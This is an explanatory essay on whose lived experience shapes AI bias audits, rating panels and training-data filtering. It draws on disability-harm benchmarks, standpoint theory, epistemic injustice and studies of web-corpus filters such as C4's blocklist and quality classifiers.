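# Whose experience is represented in AI bias audits and evaluation panels

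## What does it mean for a group's experience to be represented?

A bias audit is a structured check of whether an AI system treats or depicts groups of people differently in ways that harm them. Some audits compare outcomes, such as the shares of men and women a hiring tool sends on to interview. Others ask people to judge a chatbot's replies to questions. These people are raters (many papers call them annotators or labellers), and the raters whose judgments are used to measure a system make up its evaluation panel. Some places require audits by law. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool that has not had a bias audit, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

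In both audits and panels, someone has to decide what counts as harm, and people decide that partly from what has happened to them. This explains the interest in lived experience, which is what a person has gone through directly rather than what others have said or written about it. Lived experience matters most for marginalised groups, whose social position gives them less power over institutions and over how others describe them. Which groups are marginalised depends on the place. For example, caste shapes hiring in India, but the usual American list of race, sex and age leaves it out.

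### A compliment about shopping

In an invented example, a woman who uses a wheelchair asks a chatbot whether her nearest supermarket has a step-free entrance, and mentions that she will be going alone. The chatbot answers correctly, then adds that it is inspiring that she does her own shopping. Many people without a disability would read this as kind, but many disabled people would find it condescending, because the praise only makes sense if nobody expected her to manage.

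Researchers have recorded similar cases. Disabled people took up chatbots early and use them heavily. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a paper on what disabled users tell AI assistants, cites focus groups in which disabled participants found chatbots' replies subtly offensive. For *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) collected 200 social media comments, 175 of them ableist (prejudiced against disabled people), and asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people to score them. One comment congratulated a disabled person on being so brave. A disabled participant responded that most disabled people do not want "pity or words of unwanted encouragement" for ordinary things such as grocery shopping.

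Raters are in-group if they belong to the group the content concerns, and out-group otherwise. On a ten-point scale of ableism, in-group raters gave the ableist comments an average of 7.15 and out-group raters gave them 6.19. The out-group raters also saw harm, but scored it about a point lower. These averages combine slurs with backhanded praise, so the gap for backhanded praise alone could be larger or smaller.

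In-group raters also disagree with each other, seemingly most over this sort of remark. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) describe a test of disability harms they built at Microsoft. The shopping compliment would fall under "pity and glorification", one of the test's twelve categories. Pairs of raters, drawn from four people with lived experience of disability, marked each chatbot reply as harmful or safe. Their agreement in this category was 0.09, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. No other category scored lower. A single wheelchair user on a panel therefore cannot settle whether the compliment is harmful. She may bring experiential knowledge, the ability to recognise, explain or predict something because she has lived it, but philosophers dispute how far living through something yields knowledge that others lack.

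### Harm that leaves no record

In a 2017 lecture, Kate Crawford, co-founder of the research institute AI Now, distinguished allocative harms from representational harms, and most later work has kept the distinction. As Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias* reported it, an allocative harm occurs when a system withholds an opportunity or resource, such as a mortgage. A representational harm occurs when a system reinforces the subordination of a group, for instance by demeaning or stereotyping its members, whether or not anyone loses a resource. The shopping compliment is a representational harm, even though the woman got the information she wanted.

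A rejected job application is easy to count because it has an applicant, a date and an outcome, and an auditor can compare rejection rates between groups. When a chatbot gives a disabled user a patronizing compliment, there is a transcript but no outcome, and it is not obvious what unit of harm an auditor would count. The user might shrug it off, or she might shrug off the first such compliment but not the fiftieth. A non-disabled user who sees many such replies might slowly come to expect less of disabled colleagues, and that change would not appear in any log.

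Chien and Danks (2024) argue in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* that representational harms consist partly of changes in what people believe and feel. They give the example of a loan applicant whom an algorithm wrongly marks as a credit risk but who gets the loan anyway. The applicant loses nothing material but may still think less of themselves. Chien and Danks point to existing psychological questionnaires on stress or self-esteem as possible measures. But a company that surveyed users after every conversation would hear mainly from those willing to answer, and a low self-esteem score does not identify its cause. The scale of analysis also matters, since an effect too small to notice in one person can add up across a group, and a group average can hide one person's severe discouragement.

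*Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of AI ethics measures, also lists more measures for allocative harm (198) than for representational harm (104). The 12 practitioners interviewed for *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) wanted to use public measures of representational harm but often could not.

Representational harm can also lead to allocative harm. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) describes an experiment with two résumés that differed only in whether they mentioned disability. ChatGPT often added excessive praise to the résumé that mentioned it, while subtly playing down the candidate's experience. An employer who relied on that assessment might well hire the other candidate.

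### Four points where experience enters or drops out

The compliment originates in the training corpus, the text from which the chatbot learned. Newspapers have printed many features about disabled people triumphing over adversity. Disabled people's own accounts of strangers praising them for buying milk are presumably rarer, and appear in different places. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) compared 1,250 Reddit posts by disabled people with posts that three language models wrote when told to imagine being disabled. About 53% of the real posts were negative in tone, while between 96% and 99.7% of the models' posts were positive. Words such as "journey", "grateful" and "inspire" were characteristic of the models' posts, and "job", "pain" and "doctor" of the real ones.

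Some of that gap comes from the comparison, because one of the six forums was for people with depression, and people often go to forums when they have a problem. The models were also older ones, such as GPT-4o mini. Developers train models further to avoid giving offence, and Bombieri and colleagues think this can go too far and make them relentlessly cheerful, so the gap doesn't prove that the corpus lacked disabled people's writing.

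Developers use quality filters, which can be rules or classifiers, to choose which documents stay in the training corpus. Suppose one filter removes text that looks toxic. In studies that Bombieri and colleagues review, older language models scored sentences as more negative or toxic simply because they contained disability-related words. An angry post by a wheelchair user who is sick of being called inspiring would contain such words, and probably some swearing. A filter with the same fault would remove that post and keep the uplifting newspaper feature.

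Raters on the evaluation panel then see two draft replies, one with the compliment and one without, and choose the better one. If all of them are out-group raters and most find the reply with the compliment warmer, the developer may train the chatbot to produce more replies like it. The raters did roughly what the developer asked by preferring the friendlier answer, so this can happen without any carelessness on their part.

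The last point is the design of the audit, where someone specifies which harms to look for and which groups to compare. *Robots Beware* (2021), a note on the New York law by the law firm Fisher Phillips, says the required audit covers race, ethnicity and sex. Disability is not on that list, so a hiring tool could treat wheelchair users badly and still pass.

The harms an audit checks for matter as much as the groups it covers. *ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025) had six language models write 2,820 conversations between hiring managers about job candidates. The study checked these for eight harms, including "inspiration porn", the disability-studies term for holding someone up as admirable because of their disability rather than for anything they have done. At least one harm appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates. Four widely used toxicity detectors flagged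 none of the generated conversations.

The same checklist found a harm in 43.3% of conversations about candidates with no stated identity, and a sceptic could fairly call some of what it flags harmless, so we can't assume that 99.7% is the true rate and zero is the error. Still, a detector built to find abuse will not flag a compliment, and an audit that relied on such a detector would pass the shopping reply without anyone having considered it.

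### Presence, elicitation and influence

When a company says that its evaluation represents disabled people, it could mean that disabled people were there (presence), that someone drew out what they know (elicitation), or that what they said changed the result (influence). An evaluation can easily achieve one of these without achieving all three.

A panel can include members of a group without eliciting their experience. For example, a wheelchair user on a panel might be shown a chatbot's reply and asked only whether it is toxic, yes or no. She sees a problem with the reply but wouldn't call it toxic, so she answers "no" and moves on to the next item. The company can truthfully report that it had a disabled rater, but its results are the same as they would have been without her.

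If the form also had a comment box, she could write two sentences about what it is like when people applaud her for buying groceries. But the other four raters could still mark the reply as harmless, making that the majority label, and her comment could stay in a spreadsheet column that no one opens. Her knowledge would then be recorded without influencing the result.

In the study by Kim and colleagues, paired raters disagreed on 143 of 525 replies, and a fifth person decided those cases. This person had experience of red-teaming (testing a system by deliberately trying to draw harmful outputs from it) but no lived experience of disability. Kim and colleagues report that the fifth rater flagged fewer subtle harms than raters whose own experience matched the category. The difference in totals is modest. The fifth rater called 57 of the disputed replies (40%) harmful, compared with half of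 the original labels on those replies, since each pair had split. One person's decisions are weak evidence about what outsiders miss, but the arrangement let an outsider decide the replies on which disabled raters had disagreed.

The same project gave disabled people influence at an earlier stage. More than 100 took part in workshops on what goes wrong when they use AI. Disabled contributors to the list of harms had an effective veto, because a proposed category was left out if the people it would affect did not recognise it as meaningful. This influence matters because the list determines what every later rater looks for. It was limited, however, because a category also had to be observable in the models' replies, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a company that builds AI may prefer harms it can fix.

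A group's knowledge can also be represented without its members taking part. Phutane, Jung and colleagues drew their eight harms from disability-studies writing before four experts with lived experience of disability helped to refine them. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) asked disabled participants to compare notes on ableist language written by trained members of the disability community with notes written by GPT-4o. The participants agreed with both equally and preferred the model's for their consistency and accessible style, though they valued the emotional depth of the human ones. A good deal of what disabled people know about ableist language had evidently reached the model through text. However, recognising condescension in a sentence when asked to look for it is easier than avoiding it in an answer about a supermarket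 entrance.

### Reasons to include people, and what it costs them

*Representation in AI Evaluations* (Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by researchers at DeepMind, gives two kinds of reason for wanting representation. The practical one is that a test covering more groups finds more faults. The paper's example is a Portuguese hate speech detector. The word "bicha" means a queue in Portugal and is a slur in Brazil. A random scrape of the web would consist mostly of Brazilian text, so a detector could score well on it and fail in Lisbon or Maputo.

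They therefore argue that a group's share of the test should depend on how differently the group experiences the issue being tested, not on its share of the population. A panel of ten that mirrored the world's population would have one or two disabled members and quite possibly no wheelchair user. Few test-builders seem to have thought about this. Bergman and colleagues examined 32 papers from a 2022 conference track on datasets and benchmarks and found that three explicitly considered groups when building the dataset.

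Their other reason is fairness. Some groups may have a right to have their experiences, views and welfare taken into account, whether or not this improves the test. If non-disabled raters were trained well enough to catch every condescending reply, the practical case for recruiting disabled raters would disappear, but the fairness case would remain. Neither reason is served much by a rater's presence alone, because raters who are never asked for their views find no extra faults and have no say.

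The burdens fall largely on the people a company recruits. To count the woman as a wheelchair user, the company has to record that she is one, and Bergman and colleagues note that being in a dataset typically means accepting surveillance. If she is the only one, an analyst may give her answers extra weight, which they liken to tokenism. The weighting repeats her opinions without adding those of any other wheelchair user. Raters may also face ambiguous tasks in software that does not let them skip an item, and reading slurs can hurt them. To soften this, Phutane and colleagues worded their questions about a third person. They also let participants skip or stop, and paid up to $10 for a survey they expected to take 15 minutes.

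A group does not always need more data collected about it. Predictive policing systems in the United States over-represent African American communities, which have no meaningful power over how those systems are designed or tested. Bergman and colleagues outline a "ladder of representation" that runs from exclusion through tokenism to a community's control over its own data. They call inclusion in evaluation data the bare minimum. Some communities may reasonably decline even that, because a better evaluation still mainly serves the product's owner.

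## Does living through something give knowledge that others lack?

Standpoint theorists hold that marginalised people are often better placed than others to understand how power works. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* traces the idea to Hegel's account of master and slave, from which later thinkers concluded that oppression is easier to understand from the slave's side. Marxists made a similar argument about industrial workers, and in the 1970s feminist scholars extended it to women. One reason standpoint theorists give is that people with less power have to study those with more. Under colonial rule, for example, Māori people had to learn English to get by, while settlers could manage without learning Māori.

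### Three claims and what they predict

Most versions of the theory share three claims, which *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) applies to AI.

According to the situated knowledge thesis, what people are in a position to know depends on their history and social situation. In an example by Terri Elliot, one person walks up to a building and sees the entrance, while a wheelchair user sees a stack of stairs and no ramp. If the thesis is true, in-group and out-group raters who read the same chatbot reply under the same instructions will notice different things, though it doesn't follow that either group is right.

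According to the achievement thesis, people develop a standpoint by reflecting together on what keeps a group down and by resisting it. Nobody is born with this set of concepts and habits of attention. Ratings should then vary a good deal within the in-group. A wheelchair user who has spent years in a disability-rights group should judge the compliment about shopping differently from one who has never discussed such things, and a non-disabled person who did the same work might agree with the activist. Kim and colleagues found near-chance agreement on "pity and glorification", which fits this prediction but could also mean that the category was badly defined.

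The epistemic advantage thesis holds that people with a marginalised group's standpoint often know more about some subjects, especially how others treat the group. Fazelpour and Fleisher's example is a Black American woman who recognises "Strong Black Woman" as a harmful stereotype where others hear praise. If the thesis is right, such raters should be more accurate on a panel, but testing this requires a measure of accuracy other than the raters' own votes. Disabled raters gave higher scores than non-disabled raters in the study by Phutane and colleagues, but that difference doesn't show which group was right. It would be stronger evidence if disabled raters were better at predicting, for example, which replies make disabled users stop using a product.

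### Being doubted, and lacking the word

People can also fail to convey what they know. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker described two ways this happens. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads a hearer to believe a speaker less than the speaker deserves. In hermeneutical injustice, a society lacks a shared concept for some experience, so the people who have it struggle to understand or explain it.

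*Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness* (Vanello, 2025) retells one of Fricker's cases, that of Carmita Wood, an administrator at Cornell University. An eminent academic repeatedly harassed Wood and forced kisses on her in a lift. She developed physical pains, asked for a transfer, did not get one and quit. When she applied for unemployment insurance, she had to give her reason for leaving. She had no phrase like "sexual harassment" to use, so she said the reasons were personal, and the office turned down her claim. On the account Vanello gives, such concepts arise when people with similar experiences meet and work out what those experiences have in common. Anyone can then learn the concept, including people who have never had the experience.

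*Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi, 2026) extends both ideas to software that labels, ranks and moderates what people say. It measures each injustice as a gap, Δ = |I* − I|, between an ideal condition I* and the actual one I. For testimonial injustice, I* is how reliable a speaker is and I is how much credibility the speaker gets. Suppose a wheelchair user's reports about step-free entrances are right 90% of the time, but a maps app weights them as if they were right 60% of the time, because other users see no problem at the door and vote her reports unhelpful. The gap is 0.3, and fewer people see her reports. On Fricker's account, this is an injustice only if prejudice caused the votes, and some voters may be ignorant rather than prejudiced. The formula also requires knowing how reliable she is. Someone can check a report of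 a step by visiting the entrance, but there is no independent record for checking a report of condescension.

As an AI example of hermeneutical injustice, suppose twenty employers use the same screening software, and it marks down an applicant for a two-year employment gap caused by illness. If she has never come across the idea of algorithmic discrimination, she may conclude that her CV is badly written. She then won't complain, so an auditor who relies on complaints will never hear of her.

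The wheelchair user whose rating form offers only "toxic" or "not toxic" has a slightly different problem, because she may know the term "inspiration porn" but have no way to record it on the form. Quaresmini and colleagues list this separately as contributory injustice, in which a marginalised group has developed a concept that others do not adopt. A developer can fix this by adding a category to the form, but only if someone has already named the harm.

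People can also believe a speaker too much. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, argue that language models get more credibility than they deserve. If a user feels patronised by a remark and a fluent chatbot tells her it was kind, she might well start to doubt herself.

### Could an outsider know the same things?

The philosopher Lidal Dror thinks that oppressed people tend to know more about how oppression works, since they have more relevant experience and more reason to pay attention, but that others could acquire the same knowledge in other ways. Vanello describes Dror's thought experiment about Jane, a white expert on the American civil rights movement who knows every fact, including the moral facts, about the oppression of Black people in the United States. Jane cannot know what racism feels like to a Black woman. Dror finds it implausible that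 she therefore understands any less about how racism operates, because what makes oppression wrong is largely how people are treated, and anyone can study that.

A recruiter can accept all of this and still want wheelchair users on the panel, because few people who rate chatbot replies for an hourly wage are like Jane. If most of the available non-disabled raters have never wondered why a wheelchair user might dislike being praised for shopping, then wheelchair users' tendency to know more is reason enough to hire them. Jane also presumably learned her facts largely from Black people who had described their lives.

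Dror's argument seems to work better for allocative harms than for representational ones. Whether a bank refused someone a loan is a fact about treatment, but whether the fiftieth compliment about shopping wears a person down depends partly on what it is like to receive it. Dror makes an exception for claims whose truth depends on the experience itself. Vanello goes further, arguing that part of what is wrong with sexual harassment is the pain of having to fit it into one's own life story, which other people can understand only to a degree, by listening. Vanello also points out that a historian's account of the Holocaust, however expert, cannot simply replace a survivor's testimony. A chatbot's compliment is so much milder than either example that it is unclear how far the argument applies to it.

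Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, worries that privileged people too readily excuse themselves by saying they cannot know. This excuse relies on two premises: that only members of a marginalised group can achieve its standpoint, and that people without that standpoint inevitably miss things that matter. Tilton accepts the second premise but rejects the first. Her evidence includes the work of two white American feminists. Susan Brownmiller's 1975 book on rape drew on the racist myth of the Black rapist, which Gerda Lerner had already criticised in 1972, explaining how it harmed Black women too. Since Lerner avoided Brownmiller's mistake, being white cannot have made it inevitable.

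Tilton still thinks that marginalisation helps, because it supplies evidence, an incentive to use it, and what she calls friction, a mismatch between what society says about people and what they know of themselves. For example, a disabled woman may be told that her shopping trip is inspiring when she knows she only went out to buy milk. Non-disabled people don't meet that mismatch in daily life, so they have to learn about it from disabled people, by reading their accounts and talking to them, and question their own assumptions. If Tilton is right, a company cannot excuse a condescending chatbot by saying that its non-disabled staff could not have known it was condescending.

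Outsiders can overrate what they have learned, though. Tilton takes seriously Mariana Ortega's account of "loving, knowing ignorance", in which well-meaning white feminists read and cite some women of colour but still misunderstand them. An afternoon of disability-awareness training could easily leave raters overestimating how well they understand disabled people.

Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, compares achieving a standpoint to professional training. A patient who reads a file recording anxiety, a fast heartbeat and a flushed face thinks of panic attacks, while a doctor reading the same file infers high blood pressure. Toole argues that consciousness-raising, in which people meet to compare experiences and look for patterns, trains judgment in a similar way, so that someone who has done it may see sexual harassment where another person sees harmless flirting.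 Toole concludes that belonging to a particular social group is neither necessary nor sufficient for this trained judgment, although some of the experiences it draws on are available only to members.

### Who speaks for the group?

Critics have long objected that standpoint theory treats groups as uniform, as if all women or all disabled people knew the same things. Defenders usually reply that a standpoint takes work, so group members don't have it automatically. Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, adds that social location is not the same as a demographic category. In a case borrowed from an earlier paper by Toole, Elsabeth, a student who uses a wheelchair, reports in a college survey that the building isn't accessible. Another student, Janie, says things seem fine to her. A support assistant who went everywhere with Elsabeth would gradually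 notice the same barriers.

Milanovich also thinks Elsabeth can fill in the survey well without a standpoint, just from moving around the building. But Elsabeth might need a standpoint to recognise that any shame she feels about her body comes from other people's ideals, or that trans students share her need for safe and accessible bathrooms.

If a standpoint has to be achieved through work, someone has to decide who has done enough. The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright suspects that educated people will decide, and that achieving a standpoint will come to mean learning to "agree with what people with humanities Ph.Ds already think". As Milanovich reports, Bright would drop the achievement thesis and define a group's standpoint as the view that would win a hypothetical majority vote among everyone affected and marginalised. Bright uses Condorcet's jury theorem to argue that this view has an advantage.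 If each voter independently has a better than even chance of being right, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right rises with the size of the group. For example, if 101 such voters each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

If each voter instead has a 40% chance of being right, the majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time. This gives weight to Milanovich's main objection, that marginalised people live among the same misinformation, advertising and prejudice as everyone else, and a majority may have absorbed a demeaning view of their own group. If most wheelchair users had learned to be grateful for any kind word, they would vote that the shopping compliment is harmless. Milanovich would first ask how they came to think so. Milanovich answers the charge of elitism by saying that a standpoint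 is always open to revision, and has failed if it doesn't fit members' experience.

That reply is of limited use to someone assembling a panel. Bright's proposal at least suggests a way to proceed, by drawing a broad sample of wheelchair users and counting their answers. Milanovich offers no test for who has achieved a standpoint, and both Toole and Tilton admit that it is hard to tell. But a count doesn't show why people answered as they did, and it would do little to identify a harm that most of the group cannot yet put into words, as was the case for Carmita Wood.

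Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, another philosopher, warns that the people who get into the room where decisions are made are rarely typical of their group. For a rating panel, that room is often an online labelling platform. Joining one requires a computer, a reliable connection and the stamina for repetitive work, so disabled people in care homes, or those with severe fatigue, will mostly be missing. Táíwò suggests that people may learn more from "the rooms we don't enter" than from anything said inside. Milanovich sees this as close to what standpoint theorists already argue. Táíwò's warning is still a reason not to treat a panel's majority as the group's majority, because Bright's imagined vote includes the people who never got in.

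### What a mixed panel adds

Fazelpour and Fleisher endorse standpoint theory, but much of their case for mixed panels doesn't depend on it. People with different backgrounds bring different knowledge and ways of tackling a problem, so they are less likely to all make the same mistake. People in a uniform group also tend to assume that the others already know what they know, and they feel more pressure to conform, while people in a mixed group expect disagreement and prepare for it.

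Open disagreement also helps, because each side has to give reasons and is motivated to look for flaws in the other side's. Fazelpour and Fleisher cite research in which groups that disagreed did better on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Unresolved disagreement is useful too, because if raters split over some type of reply, a developer should be less confident in a system trained on their labels.

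Fazelpour and Fleisher expect these benefits of diversity to matter little in routine tasks and more in complex or uncertain ones, including some that look purely factual. They imagine an evaluator who spots a privacy risk in a model's output because she knows of other datasets that an attacker could combine with it. Most of the benefits also require people to talk, or at least to see each other's reasons. Raters usually work alone, so research on group discussion is weak evidence about them. Fazelpour and Fleisher make much the same point, and they use the term "perspectival homogenisation" for development practices that unjustifiably suppress disagreement. One modest remedy is to collect reasons along with ratings. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe "reflexive annotation", in which raters also write down how their own position influenced the label they chose.

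In a footnote, Fazelpour and Fleisher add that weaker premises can support a similar argument. Feminist empiricists use differences in evidence alone to explain much of what standpoint theorists describe, and Bright argues that, given how the world is, any empiricist should accept many similar commitments. A developer who finds consciousness-raising far-fetched could still recruit wheelchair users because they have heard more of these compliments. But having more evidence doesn't make someone better at interpreting it, so the weaker premises give the developer good reason to ask wheelchair users what they think and why, but less reason to defer to their verdict.

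### Choosing raters

The cheapest way to recruit in-group raters is by demographic category. Fazelpour and Fleisher warn that hiring more people from a group will not repair a hate-speech dataset if those people haven't had the chance to develop the relevant expertise, and that it may leave the developer falsely confident. Categories are still useful when the recruiter knows nothing else about a candidate because, as the blog post *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* notes, social location can stand in for sources of advantage that nobody can observe. "Disabled" is a crude stand-in for experience of using a wheelchair, since it would also admit a deaf man who has never used one. Developers would still need demographic categories to compare groups, or to meet the fairness argument for including them.

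Recruiting by relevant experience means asking candidates whether they have used a wheelchair in public over the past year, and perhaps how strangers behaved. This identifies people with the right evidence, and a slightly wider question would also include Elsabeth's assistant. It is probably enough for checking a chatbot's answers about supermarket entrances. It may not be enough for recognizing condescension, because two people can receive the same compliment for years and only one of them may ever wonder what it implies.

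A developer who wants candidates to demonstrate skill could show them a few replies and ask them to explain what, if anything, is wrong. A well-read non-disabled candidate might pass and a wheelchair user might fail, which is consistent with Toole's and Tilton's arguments. But someone has to mark the answers, and candidates may pass by agreeing with the marker, which is Bright's complaint again. Candidates could instead predict how a large and varied sample of wheelchair users would judge each reply, and the developer could check their predictions. That would reward knowing what the group thinks, but penalise anyone who had noticed a harm before the rest of the group.

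Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend partnerships with community leaders, advocacy groups and civil society organisations, which are more likely to bring in people who have a standpoint. Táíwò would expect these people to be atypical. It might therefore be sensible to ask them to help write the list of harms, where having the right concepts matters most, and then to ask a much broader sample of wheelchair users how often those harms happen to them and how much they mind.

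## Whose lives appear in training text, and what do filters remove?

A chatbot has already learned from a training corpus, mostly text from the web, before its developer recruits raters to judge it. If that text includes few of a group's own accounts, the raters are correcting a problem that began in the training data.

### Text by a group and text about it

A corpus can mention wheelchair users constantly and still contain little of their own writing. A search for the word "wheelchair" would find text about them, such as a newspaper profile of a wheelchair user who climbed a mountain, as well as text by them, such as a forum post about a broken lift. Anyone can write about a group, but many of the members who could write from experience of belonging to it lack the time, internet connection or wish to do so in public.

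According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), an active minority of users produces most of the web's content, and people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries are overrepresented among them. The sources that developers have treated as the best text come from even narrower groups. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) notes that a relatively small number of editors, disproportionately men, write most of Wikipedia. In 2018 racial minorities made up 37% of the US population but 17% of newsroom staff. Journalists often write about poor, disabled and minority people as outsiders.

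Publishers also differ in how they write about a group. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a corpus that Google researchers made by filtering one month's crawl of the web. They counted positive and negative words, and found that 73.2% were positive in paragraphs that mentioned Jewish people and 65.7% in paragraphs that mentioned Arab people, a gap of 7.5 points. The gap was 4.5 points in New York Times articles, and there was none in articles from the Qatari broadcaster Al Jazeera. Both outlets employ professional journalists, so even this comparison is weak evidence of how most Arab people would describe their own lives.

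Some text only sounds as if members of a group wrote it. African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English with its own grammar, which many but not all Black Americans use. For *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers, all with some training in linguistics, to read texts from C4 that software had labelled as AAL. The readers thought 51% of the texts that did contain AAL features were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-made, and some of the others came from companies using borrowed slang in advertising. About 12% of the AAL-labelled documents also overlapped with hip hop lyrics, which aren't a good guide to how people talk to a chatbot.

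### What a crawler finds

Developers usually start with Common Crawl, a non-profit's free archive of public web pages. It misses conversation, private messages and anything that nobody typed. Deas and colleagues suspect that this gap matters more than any later filter. Most of the filters they tested scored transcripts of everyday conversation in African American Language higher than tweets or song lyrics, but few such transcripts exist online.

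The gaps between languages are larger. In *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, Khanna and Li (2025) compared how strong each of 7,613 languages is among its speakers with how much of it appears online. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but very little material on the sites that matter for training, while Icelandic, with about 320,000 speakers, has a disproportionate amount. About 27% of the languages were above the median in strength and below it in online presence. These languages cannot all have millions of speakers, although Khanna and Li describe them that way. A language only had to exceed the median to count as strong, and the median language is small. Khanna and Li acknowledge that people may use such languages constantly on WhatsApp, where crawlers don't collect text.

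The amount of English training text also varies by country. Dodge and colleagues checked where 175,000 pages from C4 were hosted and found just over half in the United States. For every 10,000 pages hosted there, about 340 were hosted in India, 10 in the Philippines, 6 in Pakistan and 3 in Nigeria, all countries with tens of millions of English speakers. Some Nigerian sites surely use American servers, so the true gap is smaller, though probably still very large.

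### Sorting pages by language

Software next guesses the language of each page, and developers discard pages in languages they don't want. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) tested eight common language identification tools on 373,230 lines of web text in 109 language varieties. More than 80 volunteers had marked up the text in their own languages. The team measured accuracy with F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a tool misses a language or reports it for text in another language. Averaged over the languages each tool covers, scores ranged from 43.5 to 79.3.

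The tool with the widest coverage, GlotLID, scored 93.0 on Bible text and 68.6 on the new web text. For many small languages, almost the only training material available is religious, so a tool can learn to recognise scripture but fail on posts from a football forum. The real error rates may well be worse, because Ortiz Suarez and colleagues had to use existing tools to find pages for the volunteers to check. A page that no tool recognised was unlikely to reach them, and some volunteers ran out of documents. *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026) lists other obstacles for African languages, including closely related varieties and code-switching, where a writer mixes languages. A tool could easily fail to recognise a post half in Wolof and half in French as either language.

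Language filters can also remove pages by people who write in English. C4 includes only pages that a language detection tool rated at least 99% likely to be English. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where the owners describe themselves, and ran ten filters on another page from each site. One language tool was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. The tool sometimes misjudged pages because of names of people, places and products, but some pages did contain a second language alongside English. Topic explained part of the difference, but Asian pages still got the lowest scores for English after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and length.

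### Crude rules and banned words

C4's makers then used simple rules to remove lines without closing punctuation and pages with fewer than five sentences. A wheelchair user's two-sentence post about a stranger in the supermarket would be removed if it were the only text on its page.

They also dropped every page that contained any word from a blocklist compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. This removed about 30 million of 395 million pages. When Dodge and colleagues grouped a sample of the removed pages by subject, only 31% fell into mainly sexual groups, and others concerned medicine, law or politics. The researchers also read a small sample of removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. The blocklist removed much of what its users wanted to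 remove, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

They found that the blocklist removed 42% of the pages that a classifier labelled as AAL and 32% of those labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled as white-aligned English.

That classifier was trained on tweets, and Deas and colleagues later had their three readers check its labels on C4. The readers found features of AAL in only 23% of the texts that it had labeled AAL with over 90% confidence. Many of the others were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne. The 42% may therefore reflect the vocabulary of the pages more than their dialect.

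The blocklist also can't have caused most of the shortage. By the same classifier, AAL made up about 0.11% of C4 without the blocklist and 0.07% with it. Nobody knows what the right share would be, since many Black Americans write online in mainstream English, but 0.11% is already tiny. The blocklist also changed which kind of AAL survived. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most common AAL feature in the unfiltered text but was far less common in the filtered text.

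*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested the blocklist used for C4, a 2019 dataset, and three other filters on pages from a 2024 crawl. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, the blocklist flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. For women and men, the figures were 61.4% and 47.3%. These rates are much higher than the rates for all text about these groups, because they exclude sentences that no filter flagged. A list of slurs showed a small difference in the opposite direction, flagging 3.5% of the transgender mentions and 5.7% of the cisgender ones.

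Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students what they would remove from 500 of the sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, though the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. In 16 cases, they kept a sentence because it was first-person testimony. The main figures come from counting mentions, so they show that a filter removes text about trans people but not how much of that text trans people wrote.

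### Text that resembles Wikipedia

A quality classifier scores each page by how closely it resembles text that the developer considers good. OpenAI trained one for GPT-3, its 2020 model, to separate Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this classifier from its published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. School newspapers suited this test because they are all the same kind of amateur writing, and a school's postcode gives some idea of its pupils' circumstances.

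Newspapers from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. The average score rose by about one percentage point when local home values doubled, or when the share of adults with a degree rose by 17 percentage points. Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools, although a poor rural school would lose a little on each.

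Style and subject may matter more for lived experience. Opinion pieces that used "I", "we" or "you" scored about 5 points lower than similar pieces without them, and people mostly use "I" to say what has happened to them. Pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food.

Gururangan and colleagues found something similar in 12,100 essays from an English proficiency test. The classifier's scores were strongly related to the essay question but only weakly related to the examiners' marks. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored very well, while essays on whether to travel in a group, which tend to draw on personal experience, scored badly. The scores did not measure accuracy either, since unreliable news sites scored about the same as reliable ones.

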